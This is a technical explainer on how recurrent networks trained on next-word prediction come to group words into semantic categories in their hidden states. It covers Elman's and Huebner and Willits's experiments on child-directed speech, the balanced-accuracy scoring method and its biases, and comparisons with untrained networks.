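# Semantic categories in the hidden states of recurrent networks, and how context changes them

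## Recurrent networks, semantic categories and context

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, forward from each item to the next. When the items are words, the hidden state after each word depends on that word and the words before it. Since about 1990, cognitive scientists and computational linguists have examined these states to find out what a network learns about language when trained only to predict the next word. Among other things, they check whether the states group by meaning, so that those for *dog* and *wolf* resemble each other more than those for *dog* and *spoon*.

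Part of the interest comes from child psychology, where researchers disagree about how much a child could learn about meaning from the statistics of speech alone. Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, describe the dispute with two metaphors from the psychologists Waxman and Gelman. The first is the child as data analyst, who builds webs of association from what she hears and sees, and the second is the child as theorist, who has or constructs abstract concepts and uses them to organise the input. A network that only predicts words fits the first metaphor closely. If its hidden states separate animals from fruit, the word sequences contained the information needed to separate them, though children may not use it.

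Most language models in 2026 are transformers, which have no recurrent state. But they also learn by predicting words, and much the same questions arise about their internal vectors.

### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that receives "Thanks for all the" and computes the probability that the next word is *fish*. The training text needs no labels, because the correct answer at each point is the next word in the text.

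The network receives each word as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the position of the current word and 0 everywhere else. In the networks of Huebner and Willits, the list had 4,096 positions. All one-hot vectors are equally far from each other, so the input for *dog* is no closer to the input for *wolf* than to the input for *spoon*. Any grouping that later appears in the hidden states must therefore come from the training sequences.

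The simplest of these architectures is the *simple recurrent network*, or SRN, which Jeffrey Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced. It has one hidden layer, which feeds back into itself at the next word. Two equations describe it:

$$h_t = f(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the one-hot vector of the word at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state after that word. The matrix $W_x$ holds the weights from the input to the hidden layer, $W_h$ those from the previous hidden state to the current one, and $W_y$ those from the hidden layer to the output. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The function $f$ maps each number into a fixed range, commonly −1 to 1 (the hyperbolic tangent, tanh) or 0 to 1 (the sigmoid). Elman drew the same network with a set of "context units", into which the network copies its hidden layer after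 every word.

The softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate words become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then compares these probabilities with the actual next word. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word, and its calculation does not use semantic categories. The loss is about 0.4 if that probability was 0.67 and about 2.4 if it was 0.09. Backpropagation through time works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, including through earlier words, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

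### The same word after different words

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what the recurrent term does. Suppose the vocabulary is *the*, *hot* and *dog*, the hidden layer has two units, $f$ is tanh, $b$ is zero, and the state before the first word is (0, 0). The weights are invented:

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

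Multiplying $W_x$ by a one-hot vector gives one of its columns, so *the* contributes (0.8, 0.1), *hot* contributes (−0.4, 0.9) and *dog* contributes (0.3, 0.6).

When the network reads the phrase *the dog*, there is no earlier word at the first step, so the state is tanh of (0.8, 0.1), which is (0.66, 0.10). At the second step, the network multiplies that state by $W_h$, which gives (0.28, 0.38), and adds the column for *dog*. The sum is (0.58, 0.98), and its tanh is (0.52, 0.75).

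For *hot dog*, the state after *hot* is (−0.38, 0.72), and $W_h$ turns it into (−0.55, 0.17). Adding the same column for *dog* gives (−0.25, 0.77), and the final state is (−0.24, 0.65).

| Word before *dog* | Previous state | State after *dog* |
|---|---|---|
| *the* | (0.66, 0.10) | (0.52, 0.75) |
| *hot* | (−0.38, 0.72) | (−0.24, 0.65) |
| none | (0, 0) | (0.29, 0.54) |

The input *dog* was identical each time, but the three states differ, even in the sign of the first unit. A network with random weights would also produce different states, so a difference between contexts is not by itself evidence of sensitivity to meaning.

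The SRN has trouble with distance. In *The flights the airline was canceling were full*, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the verb *were* has to agree with *flights*, five words earlier. During training the error signal travels backward through repeated multiplications, and it often shrinks to almost nothing on the way, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem. The long short-term memory network, or *LSTM*, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, and three learned gates that control it:

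$$k_t = \sigma(W_k x_t + U_k h_{t-1}) \qquad a_t = \sigma(W_a x_t + U_a h_{t-1}) \qquad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = k_t \odot c_{t-1} + a_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate $k_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the add gate $a_t$ sets how much of the new material $g_t$ goes in, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. The network passes old memory to the next cell by scaling it and adding to it, without applying tanh again, so the memory can last across more words than the state of an SRN. For both architectures, the term *hidden state* means $h_t$, not the memory cell.

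### Meaning from the company of words

Such a network might be expected to learn something about meaning because of the *distributional hypothesis*, which states that words with similar meanings occur in similar linguistic contexts. In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) credits the American linguist Zellig Harris with stating it explicitly in 1954, and illustrates it with *cat* and *dog*, both of which fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Because the two words share many continuations, a network that has to predict what follows each one can easily make similar predictions by giving them similar hidden states.

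Strictly, the distributional hypothesis predicts a word's distribution from its meaning. Researchers who infer meaning from text use it in reverse, as Harris did. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, recount an example from his 1954 paper in which *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same environments, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of theirs. The degree of overlap indicates how close the meanings are. Harris also saw that this reverse inference can fail. The same words, *bumped into a pole*, can describe a minor accident or a meeting with someone from Poland.

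The field's slogan comes from J. R. Firth, a British contemporary of Harris, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was *ass*, which habitually appears with *you silly* and *don't be such an*. He also observed that *cows* goes with *milk* in a way that *tigresses* does not. Brunila and LaViolette argue that Harris and Firth, whom textbooks tend to cite together, held quite different theories. Harris wanted an account built from linguistic forms alone, while Firth placed every text in a "context of situation" that included the speakers, their actions and the objects around them.

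A network trained on transcripts falls on Harris's side of that divide because it gets no information about the situation. Elman repeats a comparison by the psychologist Jay McClelland, who likened the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

### Categories, relations and vectors

A *semantic category* is a set of words for things of one kind, such as mammals or fruit, that human judges choose in advance. Huebner and Willits used 29 categories, including birds, clothing, vehicles and days of the week. They chose nouns for concrete objects and other well-defined things, and kept a word only if their raters placed it unambiguously in a category with at least six other members. They used the categories to evaluate the trained network, which never received them as input.

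This measure captures one kind of relation in meaning. Two words are related *taxonomically* if they name the same kind of thing, like *dog* and *wolf*, and *thematically* if they belong to the same situation, like *dog* and *bark*. Taxonomic relatives can typically replace each other in a sentence, like Harris's *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, while thematic relatives typically occur side by side, like Firth's *cows* and *milk*. Text contains both kinds of regularity, so a network could place *dog* near *bark* and *leash*, which reflects a real relation, and still score badly against a list of mammals. A low score on categories therefore doesn't show that a network has learned nothing about meaning.

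Methods also differ in whether they assign a vector to a word or to each of its occurrences. A *static vector* is the same wherever the word occurs. Skip-gram, a 2013 method that learns by predicting the neighbours of each word, produces static vectors. These handle ambiguous words poorly. Boleda points out that *mouse* gets a single vector although a mouse that ran and a mouse that broke are different things. A *contextual vector* represents one occurrence of a word and depends on the words around it.

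Hidden states are contextual vectors, and in a left-to-right network the context consists of the earlier words. Elman wrote of his network, "There are no representations of words in isolation." He used the philosophers' terms *type* for a word in general and *token* for one occurrence of it. The hidden layer gives one vector per token. The SRN also contains a static vector for each word, its column of $W_x$, which in the worked example was (0.3, 0.6) for every occurrence of *dog*. Researchers can also make one vector per word by averaging the hidden states from all of its occurrences. This is convenient, but the average still depends on the contexts in which the word appeared.

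### Two ambiguous terms

The literature uses *probe* for two unrelated things. In Huebner and Willits (2018) and in *Order matters*, a companion study on the order in which networks receive their training material, a probe is one of 563 nouns of known category whose hidden states the experimenters compare. The term *probe word* avoids confusion with the usual sense in work on language models, where a probe is a classifier. Researchers train this classifier, called a *trained probe*, to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations without changing the model itself (Iyyer, 2024, *Probing / interpretability*). Unlike a direct comparison of the hidden states of two probe words, a trained probe adds a learner of its own to the measurement.

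*Shuffled* is more confusing, because Huebner and Willits use it in both senses in *Order matters* and combine the two in one experiment. The first sense concerns the order of the training data. They cut CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed speech to children, into 256 blocks of about 20,000 words. Some networks received the blocks in order of the age of the child addressed (*age-ordered training*) and others in random order (*random-order training*). In both cases, the sentences inside each block stayed as the adults spoke them.

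The other sense concerns the test, after the weights are fixed. With *ordered context*, the network receives a probe word after the words that preceded it in the corpus, as in *she fed the dog*. With *shuffled context*, the preceding words come in random order and the probe word stays last, as in *the she fed dog*. With *no context*, the network receives only the probe word, *dog*. All three tests can be run on networks from either training regime, and *shuffled context* always refers to the test.

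### What the experiments ask

One question is whether hidden states encode a word's category. They do if states for words in the same category are more similar to each other than to states for other words, or if a classifier can recover the category from them. The other question is how much this encoding depends on the context supplied at test.

The SRN equation shows why answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. Before $f$ is applied, the state after *she fed the dog* is the sum of a part from *dog*, a part from *she fed the*, and a constant offset. The part from *she fed the* would be the same if the last word were *wolf*, *baby* or a nonsense syllable. Two states can therefore be similar because the network has learned that the two words are alike, or because the words appeared in similar contexts, which would make the states similar even without such learning. Comparing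 ordered, shuffled and absent context is one way to distinguish these explanations.

Even when a word is presented without context, a recurrent network needs some previous state. Jurafsky and Martin start their network from zeros, while Elman set his context units to 0.5. The hidden state for a word presented alone therefore depends partly on the starting value the experimenter chose, and a network trained on running speech may have had little training in making predictions from that value.

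## Scoring categories from the similarity of hidden states

A recurrent network that reads 5 million words of speech to children produces 5 million hidden states. Huebner and Willits used a single percentage per network, called balanced accuracy, to judge whether those states group words by category. They used the same score to compare ordered, shuffled and absent context. A high score can reflect what the network has learned about words, but part of it can also come from how the score works or from the contexts in which the words happened to occur.

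### From hidden states to a percentage

The procedure begins with probe words and their judged categories. The 2018 study used 720 words, in categories that ranged from 6 words for games to 72 for mammals. *Order matters* used 563 nouns that each occurred at least ten times in the corpus, and Huebner and Willits had 20 raters judge their categories.

After training, they froze the weights and ran the corpus through the network again in windows of seven words. Each time a probe word came last in a window, they saved the hidden state. The word *helicopter* occurs 175 times in the training corpus, so it yields 175 hidden states, each a list of 512 numbers. They averaged each word's hidden states unit by unit to get a single vector for that word.

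The next step is to measure how similar every pair of words is. Huebner and Willits used the Pearson correlation:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\sum_u (a_{iu} - \bar{a}_i)(a_{ju} - \bar{a}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (a_{iu} - \bar{a}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (a_{ju} - \bar{a}_j)^2}}$$

Here $a_{iu}$ is the average activation of unit $u$ for word $i$, and $\bar{a}_i$ is the mean of that word's 512 values. The result is 1 if the two words have the same pattern of high and low units, and near 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

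A threshold $r$ turns the similarities into judgments. If $S_{ij}$ is greater than $r$, the procedure calls the pair "same category", and otherwise "different". A same-category pair that passes the threshold is a hit, and one that falls short is a miss. A pair from two different categories is a false alarm if it passes and a correct rejection if it doesn't. Each probe word then gets a balanced accuracy from all the pairs that contain it:

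$$BA_i(r) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} + \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{correct rejections} + \text{false alarms}}\right)$$

Huebner and Willits averaged this score over all probe words at each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, and reported the highest average.

The two rates are balanced because most pairs of words belong to different categories. The 720 words form 258,840 pairs, and given the category sizes in the 2018 study, only about 11,600 of them (4.5%) are same-category pairs. A rule that always answered "different" would be right 95.5% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, because it would get every different-category pair right and every same-category pair wrong.

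Huebner and Willits describe a balanced accuracy of 70%, which their SRNs reached, as a 70% chance that the network classifies a pair correctly. That would be true if same-category and different-category pairs were equally common. If the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate were both 70% for every word, the network would call about 82,000 pairs "same", but only about 8,200 of those would be from one category. A score of 70% is therefore well above chance but does not mean that the network has come close to recovering the categories.

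### Four words worked by hand

Take two animals and two fruits, with these invented similarities:

| Pair | Similarity | Same category? |
|---|---|---|
| *dog*–*cat* | .90 | yes |
| *dog*–*apple* | .75 | no |
| *apple*–*pear* | .70 | yes |
| *cat*–*apple* | .50 | no |
| *dog*–*pear* | .40 | no |
| *cat*–*pear* | .30 | no |

At a threshold of .6, both same-category pairs are hits. The only mistake is *dog*–*apple*, a false alarm that halves the correct-rejection rate for both words. Raising the threshold to .8 removes the false alarm but turns *apple*–*pear* into a miss.

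| Probe word | Hit rate, r = .6 | Correct-rejection rate, r = .6 | Balanced accuracy, r = .6 | Hit rate, r = .8 | Correct-rejection rate, r = .8 | Balanced accuracy, r = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 1 | .5 | .75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *cat* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *apple* | 1 | .5 | .75 | 0 | 1 | .5 |
| *pear* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | .5 |
| Mean | | | .875 | | | .75 |

No threshold does better than .875, so that is the score these four words would receive.

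### One threshold, chosen on the scored pairs

The search for the best threshold uses the same pairs that it then scores, which can only raise the result. Even uninformative similarities cannot score below 50%, because a threshold above all of them scores exactly 50%. The bias is large with four words. If the six similarities above were assigned to the six pairs at random, the best threshold would still score 70% on average.

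With hundreds of words, chance has much less effect, and the bias is probably small. An experimenter could remove it by choosing the threshold on one half of the words and scoring the other half. The standard errors in the 2018 study are at most 0.05 percentage points, but they come from ten networks with different starting weights, all scored on the same words. They therefore do not measure how the result would change with other words or categories.

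A more serious difficulty is that the same threshold applies to every category. In the SRN that Huebner and Willits use for their examples, the closest neighbours of *banana* are *carrot*, with a similarity of .97, and *pretzel*, *cracker*, *cheerio* and *lemon*, all at .96. The closest word to *snow* in the vocabulary is *treasure*, at .87. A threshold of .9 would therefore give *snow* no hits and a balanced accuracy of 50%, while producing false alarms for *banana* from vegetables and snacks.

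Balanced accuracies in the 2018 study ranged from just above 50% for times of day to just over 90% for days of the week. Some of that spread may come from using the same threshold for every word. In the four-word example, giving each word its own threshold would raise the mean from .875 to about .94. No threshold can remove the remaining error, because *apple* is closer to *dog* than to *pear*.

### Similarity from a few dominant units

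Another possible problem is that the vectors are *anisotropic*, meaning that they crowd into a few directions instead of spreading evenly through the space. Any two vectors then have a high similarity, even if they differ in other ways. Similarities of .9 and above between words as different as *banana* and *pretzel* suggest this problem.

A network with four hidden units can show this effect. If one word has the average vector (0.9, −0.9, 0.2, −0.2) and another has (0.9, −0.9, −0.2, 0.2), the last two units have opposite signs for the two words. Yet the vectors correlate at .91, because the first two units have large values that are the same for both. The Pearson formula subtracts each word's mean across units, which does not remove the effect of units that are always high or always low across words. Subtracting each unit's mean over the vocabulary does. If the first two units have the same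 values for all other words and the last two average zero, this leaves (0, 0, 0.2, −0.2) and (0, 0, −0.2, 0.2), which correlate at −1.

Inflation alone does not necessarily change the balanced accuracy, because the score depends on the order of the similarities. If they all rose without changing their order, the best threshold would rise too. Inflation does make raw similarities hard to compare between models. In the skip-gram model, the closest neighbour of *dog* was *pup*, at only .76, while in the SRN *dog* had five neighbours at .95. Huebner and Willits attribute the overall difference to the training algorithms.

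The score falls when the probe words differ along a dominant direction for some reason other than category, and grammar is a likely one. In the SRN, the direction with the most variance (about 18%) roughly separated nouns from other words. Most probe words behave as nouns, but *march* and *may* are frequent verbs in speech to children. Their averages can therefore end up far from that of *january* even if the network has learned much about months.

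### What an untrained network would score

Huebner and Willits compared their results with 50%, which they gave as the expected score of an untrained model. However, an untrained model may not score 50%, because the score is computed from hidden states, which depend on what the network has just read even when its weights are random. Before training, their SRNs had a perplexity of about 4,102 on held-out text, no better than guessing at random among the 4,096 vocabulary items, but this measures their predictions and not the similarity of their hidden states.

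If the weights are small and the offset is zero, tanh hardly changes its input, and the state of an SRN is approximately a sum over the words read so far:

$$h_t \approx W_x x_t + W_h W_x x_{t-1} + W_h^2 W_x x_{t-2} + \dots$$

Averaging over all occurrences of a word $w$ gives

$$\bar{h}_w \approx W_x e_w + W_h W_x\, p^{(1)}_w + W_h^2 W_x\, p^{(2)}_w + \dots$$

where $e_w$ is the one-hot vector for $w$, and $p^{(k)}_w$ lists how often each vocabulary word stands $k$ places before it. The term $W_x e_w$ is a random column and has nothing to do with category. The other terms contain real statistics of the corpus, passed through random weights.

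Suppose *dog* follows *the* 90% of the time and *some* 10% of the time, while the split is 80% and 20% for *cat* and 30% and 70% for *apple*. Let $u$ be what a preceding *the* adds to the state and $v$ what a preceding *some* adds. The context part of the average is then $0.9u + 0.1v$ for *dog*, $0.8u + 0.2v$ for *cat* and $0.3u + 0.7v$ for *apple*. The difference between *dog* and *cat* is $0.1(u - v)$, and the difference between *dog* and *apple* is $0.6(u - v)$, so *dog* is closer to *cat* than to *apple* whenever $u$ and $v$ differ. By the distributional hypothesis, words of one category tend to follow similar words, so an average over real contexts should carry some category information even in a random, untrained network.

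*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) describes a related effect in an untrained network. Earlier studies had trained recurrent networks on the Reber grammar, a small set of rules that psychologists used to generate letter strings. They reported that the hidden states formed clusters matching the states of the grammar, and credited the training. Kolen gave every valid string of up to eight letters to a network with two hidden units and random weights, and found similar clusters. The hidden states had grouped by the last two letters, which are enough to identify the current state of the grammar. He concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training".

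An explanation with a precise bound comes from Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. With small enough weights, reading a symbol brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor $C$ below 1. After two different histories, followed by the same $n$ symbols, the states can differ by at most

$$C^n \sqrt{N}$$

for a network of $N$ sigmoid units. With 16 units, two states are never more than 4 apart. If $C$ is 0.5, three shared symbols bring them within 0.5 of each other, and six within about 0.06. Networks with tanh units need smaller weights for the same guarantee, because tanh can be four times as steep as the sigmoid. The tendency is not peculiar to the SRN, as Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén point out. Typical recurrent architectures with small starting weights organise their states by the most recent input.

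Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing a trained network with the same kind of network before training to find out what training has added. Their method divides the untrained network's states into clusters, counts which symbol follows each cluster in the training sequence, and uses those frequencies as predictions. Only the trained network's improvement over these predictions should be credited to training.

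These results concern single states and abstract symbols, not averages for nouns. Frank's model in *Self-Organizing Word Representations for Fast Sentence Processing* is closer to word categories. It was tested on an artificial language of 71 words. Its recurrent weights stayed random, and a simple rule adjusted only each word's input vector so that reading the word changed the state less. The adjustment therefore depended only on the preceding words. Frank divided the average distance between words of different classes by the average distance within classes, which gives about 1 for random vectors. After training, this ratio had more than doubled. The classes were mostly grammatical, such as proper nouns and singular verbs. Singular and plural nouns remained mixed because the preceding words in this language do not distinguish them. The result shows how much structure preceding words can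 supply when the input vectors are trained but the recurrent weights are not.

For a word presented alone, 50% is a reasonable expectation before training, apart from the small bias of the threshold search. The untrained network starts from the same state for every word, so its hidden states differ only because each word has its own random column of weights. With ordered or shuffled context, 50% is too low, because the network also receives the preceding words. The size of the difference depends on the weights and the corpus, and has to be measured. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits scored their networks before training and plotted the result for each kind of context as the first of six points. These initial scores are a better baseline for the trained scores than 50%.

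### Comparing similarities without a threshold

Some measures need no threshold. One can compare every same-category pair with every different-category pair and count how often the same-category pair is more similar. In the four-word example, this is true of seven of the eight comparisons, the exception being *apple*–*pear* against *dog*–*apple*. The score of 7/8 equals the best balanced accuracy, but unlike that accuracy, this measure would average exactly 50% for random similarities. Frank's ratio also needs no threshold. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the example gives .51 between categories and .20 within them, a ratio of about 2.6.

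*Representational similarity analysis* correlates two tables of similarities over all pairs of words, one computed from the network and the other from an outside standard. The standard can assign one to pairs in the same category and zero to pairs in different categories, in which case the four words give a correlation of .70. This treats *dog*–*robin* and *dog*–*hammer* as equally dissimilar, so the standard can instead be graded, with mammals counted as closer to birds than to tools.

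Another network can also serve as the outside standard. Huebner and Willits measured the similarity of their 720 probe words to all 4,096 vocabulary words in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlation was .97 between SRNs with different starting weights and .92 between SRNs and LSTMs. It was only .28 between the LSTMs and Skip-gram, though their balanced accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. Two models can thus have nearly the same balanced accuracy even when they arrange words very differently.

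High agreement between networks is ambiguous in the same way as a high category score. Two random SRNs that read the same corpus would average over the same preceding words, so they could agree to some extent before either had learned anything. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała (2020) checked for this kind of problem when measuring how well neural models of spoken language encode phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. He applied representational similarity analysis and trained probes to the activations of both trained and randomly initialised models. When activations were pooled over a whole utterance, both methods found a robust difference between trained and random models. Chrupała still called it crucial to report results for random models. He also recommended whole-utterance analyses as a complement to trained probes on short stretches of speech, because the whole-utterance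 results were more consistent.

### Clusters when the true structure is known

Human judges decide what counts as a category of nouns, so a low score could always be due to errors in their list. Formal languages avoid this problem. A *regular language* is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. For example, a two-state machine can check whether a string contains an even number of *a*s. If a network learns such a language, one can run the machine alongside it and label every hidden state with the machine's state at that moment.

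Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, did this for 59 regular languages, most of them generated at random, with machines of up to 12 states. They trained 1,416 networks, among them SRNs and LSTMs, and analysed the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of new strings correctly. For the LSTMs, they examined the memory cell together with the hidden state. They then let several standard algorithms sort the vectors into clusters without seeing the labels, and measured how mixed each cluster was:

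$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k} \log_{|Q|} \frac{n_{qk}}{n_k}$$

Cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ vectors, of which $n_{qk}$ belong to machine state $q$, and the machine has $|Q|$ states. A cluster whose vectors all belong to one state has an ambiguity of 0. For a four-state machine, a cluster split evenly between two states has an ambiguity of .5, and one split evenly among all four has an ambiguity of 1.

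A linear classifier trained with the labels separated the machine states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so the information was nearly always in the hidden states. Clustering without labels did less well. The k-means algorithm, which requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, worked well only with at least four times as many clusters as the machine had states. With eight times as many, it sorted the vectors perfectly in 58% of the networks, but in the worst case the ambiguity was .67. Another algorithm, mean shift, was perfect in almost all of the networks, but it found as many as 1,500 clusters among 2,500 vectors, and a cluster of one or two vectors can hardly be mixed. The number of clusters therefore needs as much care as the threshold in balanced accuracy.

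In the networks that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −.87 for an SRN and −.96 for an LSTM. This fits with Kolen's result because the two kinds of task differ. The last two letters are enough to identify the state of the Reber grammar, and a random network retains them even without training. To determine whether a string has contained an even number of *a*s, a network has to keep track of the entire string.

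The networks often kept several separate groups of vectors for a single state of the machine, which is why extra clusters were needed. The same could happen with a category of nouns. Clustering can tolerate such splits because each group is still pure, but balanced accuracy penalizes them because it treats every pair within a category as one that should be similar. If a network kept farm animals and zoo animals in two tight but distant groups, *cow*–*tiger* would count as a miss, even though both groups contained only mammals.

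## How next-word prediction groups words into categories

Words for the same kind of thing tend to be followed by similar words. A network can predict what follows by giving words of the same kind similar hidden states, and training brings these states together.

### From similar continuations to similar states

Suppose a network has two hidden units and three possible next words, *ran*, *ate* and *broke*. Each word has a row in the output matrix $W_y$, and its score is the dot product of that row and the hidden state. Let the rows be (1, 0) for *ran*, (0, 1) for *ate* and (−1, −1) for *broke*. After either *dog* or *wolf*, the next word in the training text is *ran* 50% of the time, *ate* 40% and *broke* 10%. After *spoon*, the figures are 10%, 10% and 80%.

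Averaged over all occurrences of a noun, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_y^\top(\hat{y} - p)$$

where $\hat{y}$ contains the predicted probabilities and $p$ the actual frequencies. Training moves the state the opposite way, towards the rows of words that the network predicted too weakly and away from the rows of words that it predicted too strongly. From the state (0.80, −0.40), the network gives *ran* a probability of .62 and the other two words .19 each. For *dog*, that is too little *ate* and too much of the others, and the gradient is (0.04, −0.30). Subtracting half of it gives (0.78, −0.25).

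| Noun | Start | After one step | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (0.80, −0.40) | (0.78, −0.25) | (0.61, 0.39) |
| *wolf* | (−0.60, 0.50) | (−0.32, 0.57) | (0.61, 0.39) |
| *spoon* | (0.80, −0.40) | (0.23, −0.75) | (−0.69, −0.69) |

*Dog* starts from the same state as *spoon* and far from *wolf*, but it ends at the same point as *wolf* and apart from *spoon*. The starting points don't affect where the nouns end, because the loss for each noun has a single minimum.

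The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If two hidden states give identical probabilities, the scores they give the output words can differ only by a constant added to every score. With 4,096 output words and 512 hidden units, as in the networks of Huebner and Willits, this normally means that the states are identical. If the probabilities are only close, the states can still differ in directions that hardly affect the output.

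The example assumes that training can move each state freely, but training a real network changes only its weights, many of which are shared across words. It can bring the states for *dog* and *wolf* together in every context by making their columns of $W_x$ similar. The network also feeds the hidden state back in when it reads the following word, so two nouns with the same next words but different words after that may need different states.

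*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) traces such merging in a recurrent network that learned to track parity, which is whether a stream of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones. The network's distinct states first multiplied into a complete tree that fitted the training data. They began to merge just as the training loss reached zero, and the network then generalised to all other data. According to the paper, the states merge because the output changes continuously with the state. If two sequences need the same output and the first already produces it, moving the second's state closer to the first's reduces the loss. Parity is far simpler than language, but the argument does not depend on what the symbols mean.

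### Categories in an artificial language

Elman tested the idea in 1990 with a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. A program filled in 15 templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food noun, to produce 10,000 sentences of two or three words. He joined the sentences into one stream of 27,534 words, with no marks between them, and trained an SRN with 150 hidden units on six passes through the stream.

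The network could not predict the exact next word, because several words could follow at most points in a sentence. Elman therefore compared its output with how often each possible next word actually followed the sentence so far. The average cosine between the output and these frequencies was .916, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more and averaged the hidden states for each word. A clustering algorithm arranged the 29 averages in a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar ones. Verbs and nouns formed the two main branches. The verb branch divided according to whether a verb needed an object, could take one or never took one. The noun branch divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and food had branches of their own. Large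 and small animals, for example, separated because different verbs followed them in the templates, where a *dragon* or a *monster* could smash a plate but a *mouse* could not.

Elman also tested the network on a word that was not in its training data. He generated a new set of sentences in which *zog* replaced *man*, and presented them to the network once without further training. In the new tree, *zog* had the same relation to the other words as *man* had before. He compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from context.

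The result shows little about what a network learns about individual words. Training never adjusted the network's response to *zog*, so the position of *zog* in the tree must have come from the trained network's encoding of the preceding words. The mechanism in the previous example instead groups words by what comes *after* them and stores the result in the weights. Averaging over real contexts also groups words by what comes *before* them.

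Elman credits Tony Plate in a footnote with pointing out that this effect could have produced the groups in the main tree "even without learning". In response, Elman clustered all the individual hidden states instead of the averages. Every state fell in the branch of its own word, and the higher branches matched those in the main tree.

This check shows that the word just read affected the state more than its context did. It is less conclusive about the higher branches, because many clustering algorithms compare groups by average distance, which could bring back the effect Plate described. An untrained network might also keep the states for one word together, so running the same analysis before training would show how much of the tree was learned.

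Within the branches for *boy* and *girl*, the individual states for occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those for occurrences at the end. The shift from one position to another was similar for both words, so a single vector could indicate both the word and its position.

### Five million words of speech to children

Elman's templates already contained the categories, and nothing in his corpus broke the rules. Speech to children is much less tidy, so Huebner and Willits tested whether categories would also emerge from it. They used 2,873 CHILDES transcripts from 52 studies of American English-speaking families with children up to age three. They used about 5.2 million words for training, which is fewer than a typical working-class American child hears in a year, by the estimate they cite.

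The researchers trained ten SRNs and ten LSTMs, each with different starting weights, and ten Skip-gram models for comparison. In age-ordered training, the recurrent networks trained on each block several times before moving to the next. By the end of training, perplexity on unseen text had fallen from about 4,100 to 43.8 for the SRNs and 42.6 for the LSTMs. A perplexity of 40 means that predicting the next word is about as hard as guessing among 40 equally likely words.

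On the 720 probe words in 29 categories, the average balanced accuracy was 70.0% for the SRNs, 73.4% for the LSTMs and 73.7% for Skip-gram. Some of the recurrent networks' accuracy above 50% may come from averaging over similar preceding words, as with Elman's tree. Skip-gram's vectors are the trained input weights for each word, so this averaging does not contribute to its score. Skip-gram still scored as high as the LSTMs, which is good evidence that the word sequences contain category information that training can extract.

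Times scored just above 50% and days of the week just over 90%, and using one threshold for every word may explain part of this gap. It may also arise because next-word prediction groups words that appear in similar contexts. *Monday* and *Tuesday* can replace each other in almost any sentence, but *noon*, *minute* and *o'clock* need different words around them, even though adults readily group them together as times. A low score may therefore mean that speakers use the members of a category differently. Huebner and Willits add that some adult categories may matter little to children.

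To find out what else the states encoded, Huebner and Willits applied principal components analysis to the SRN's hidden states for the whole vocabulary. The method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, the noun direction, accounted for 18% of the variance. They describe it as reflecting whether a word tends to follow *the* and *my* and to precede *is* and *can*. The second, with 13%, had verbs at one end and interjections and animal noises at the other, and seemed to reflect whether a word can stand alone. The third was the first to reflect the subject of the conversation, with words for eating at one end and words for playing, singing and reading at the other.

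The strongest directions are grammatical, as expected from a network trained on prediction, because a word's part of speech restricts what can follow it more than its topic does. Huebner and Willits probably strengthened this effect by splitting off word endings and treating them as separate words. Endings such as *-ing* and *-ed* then often came directly after verbs, and the network had to predict them.

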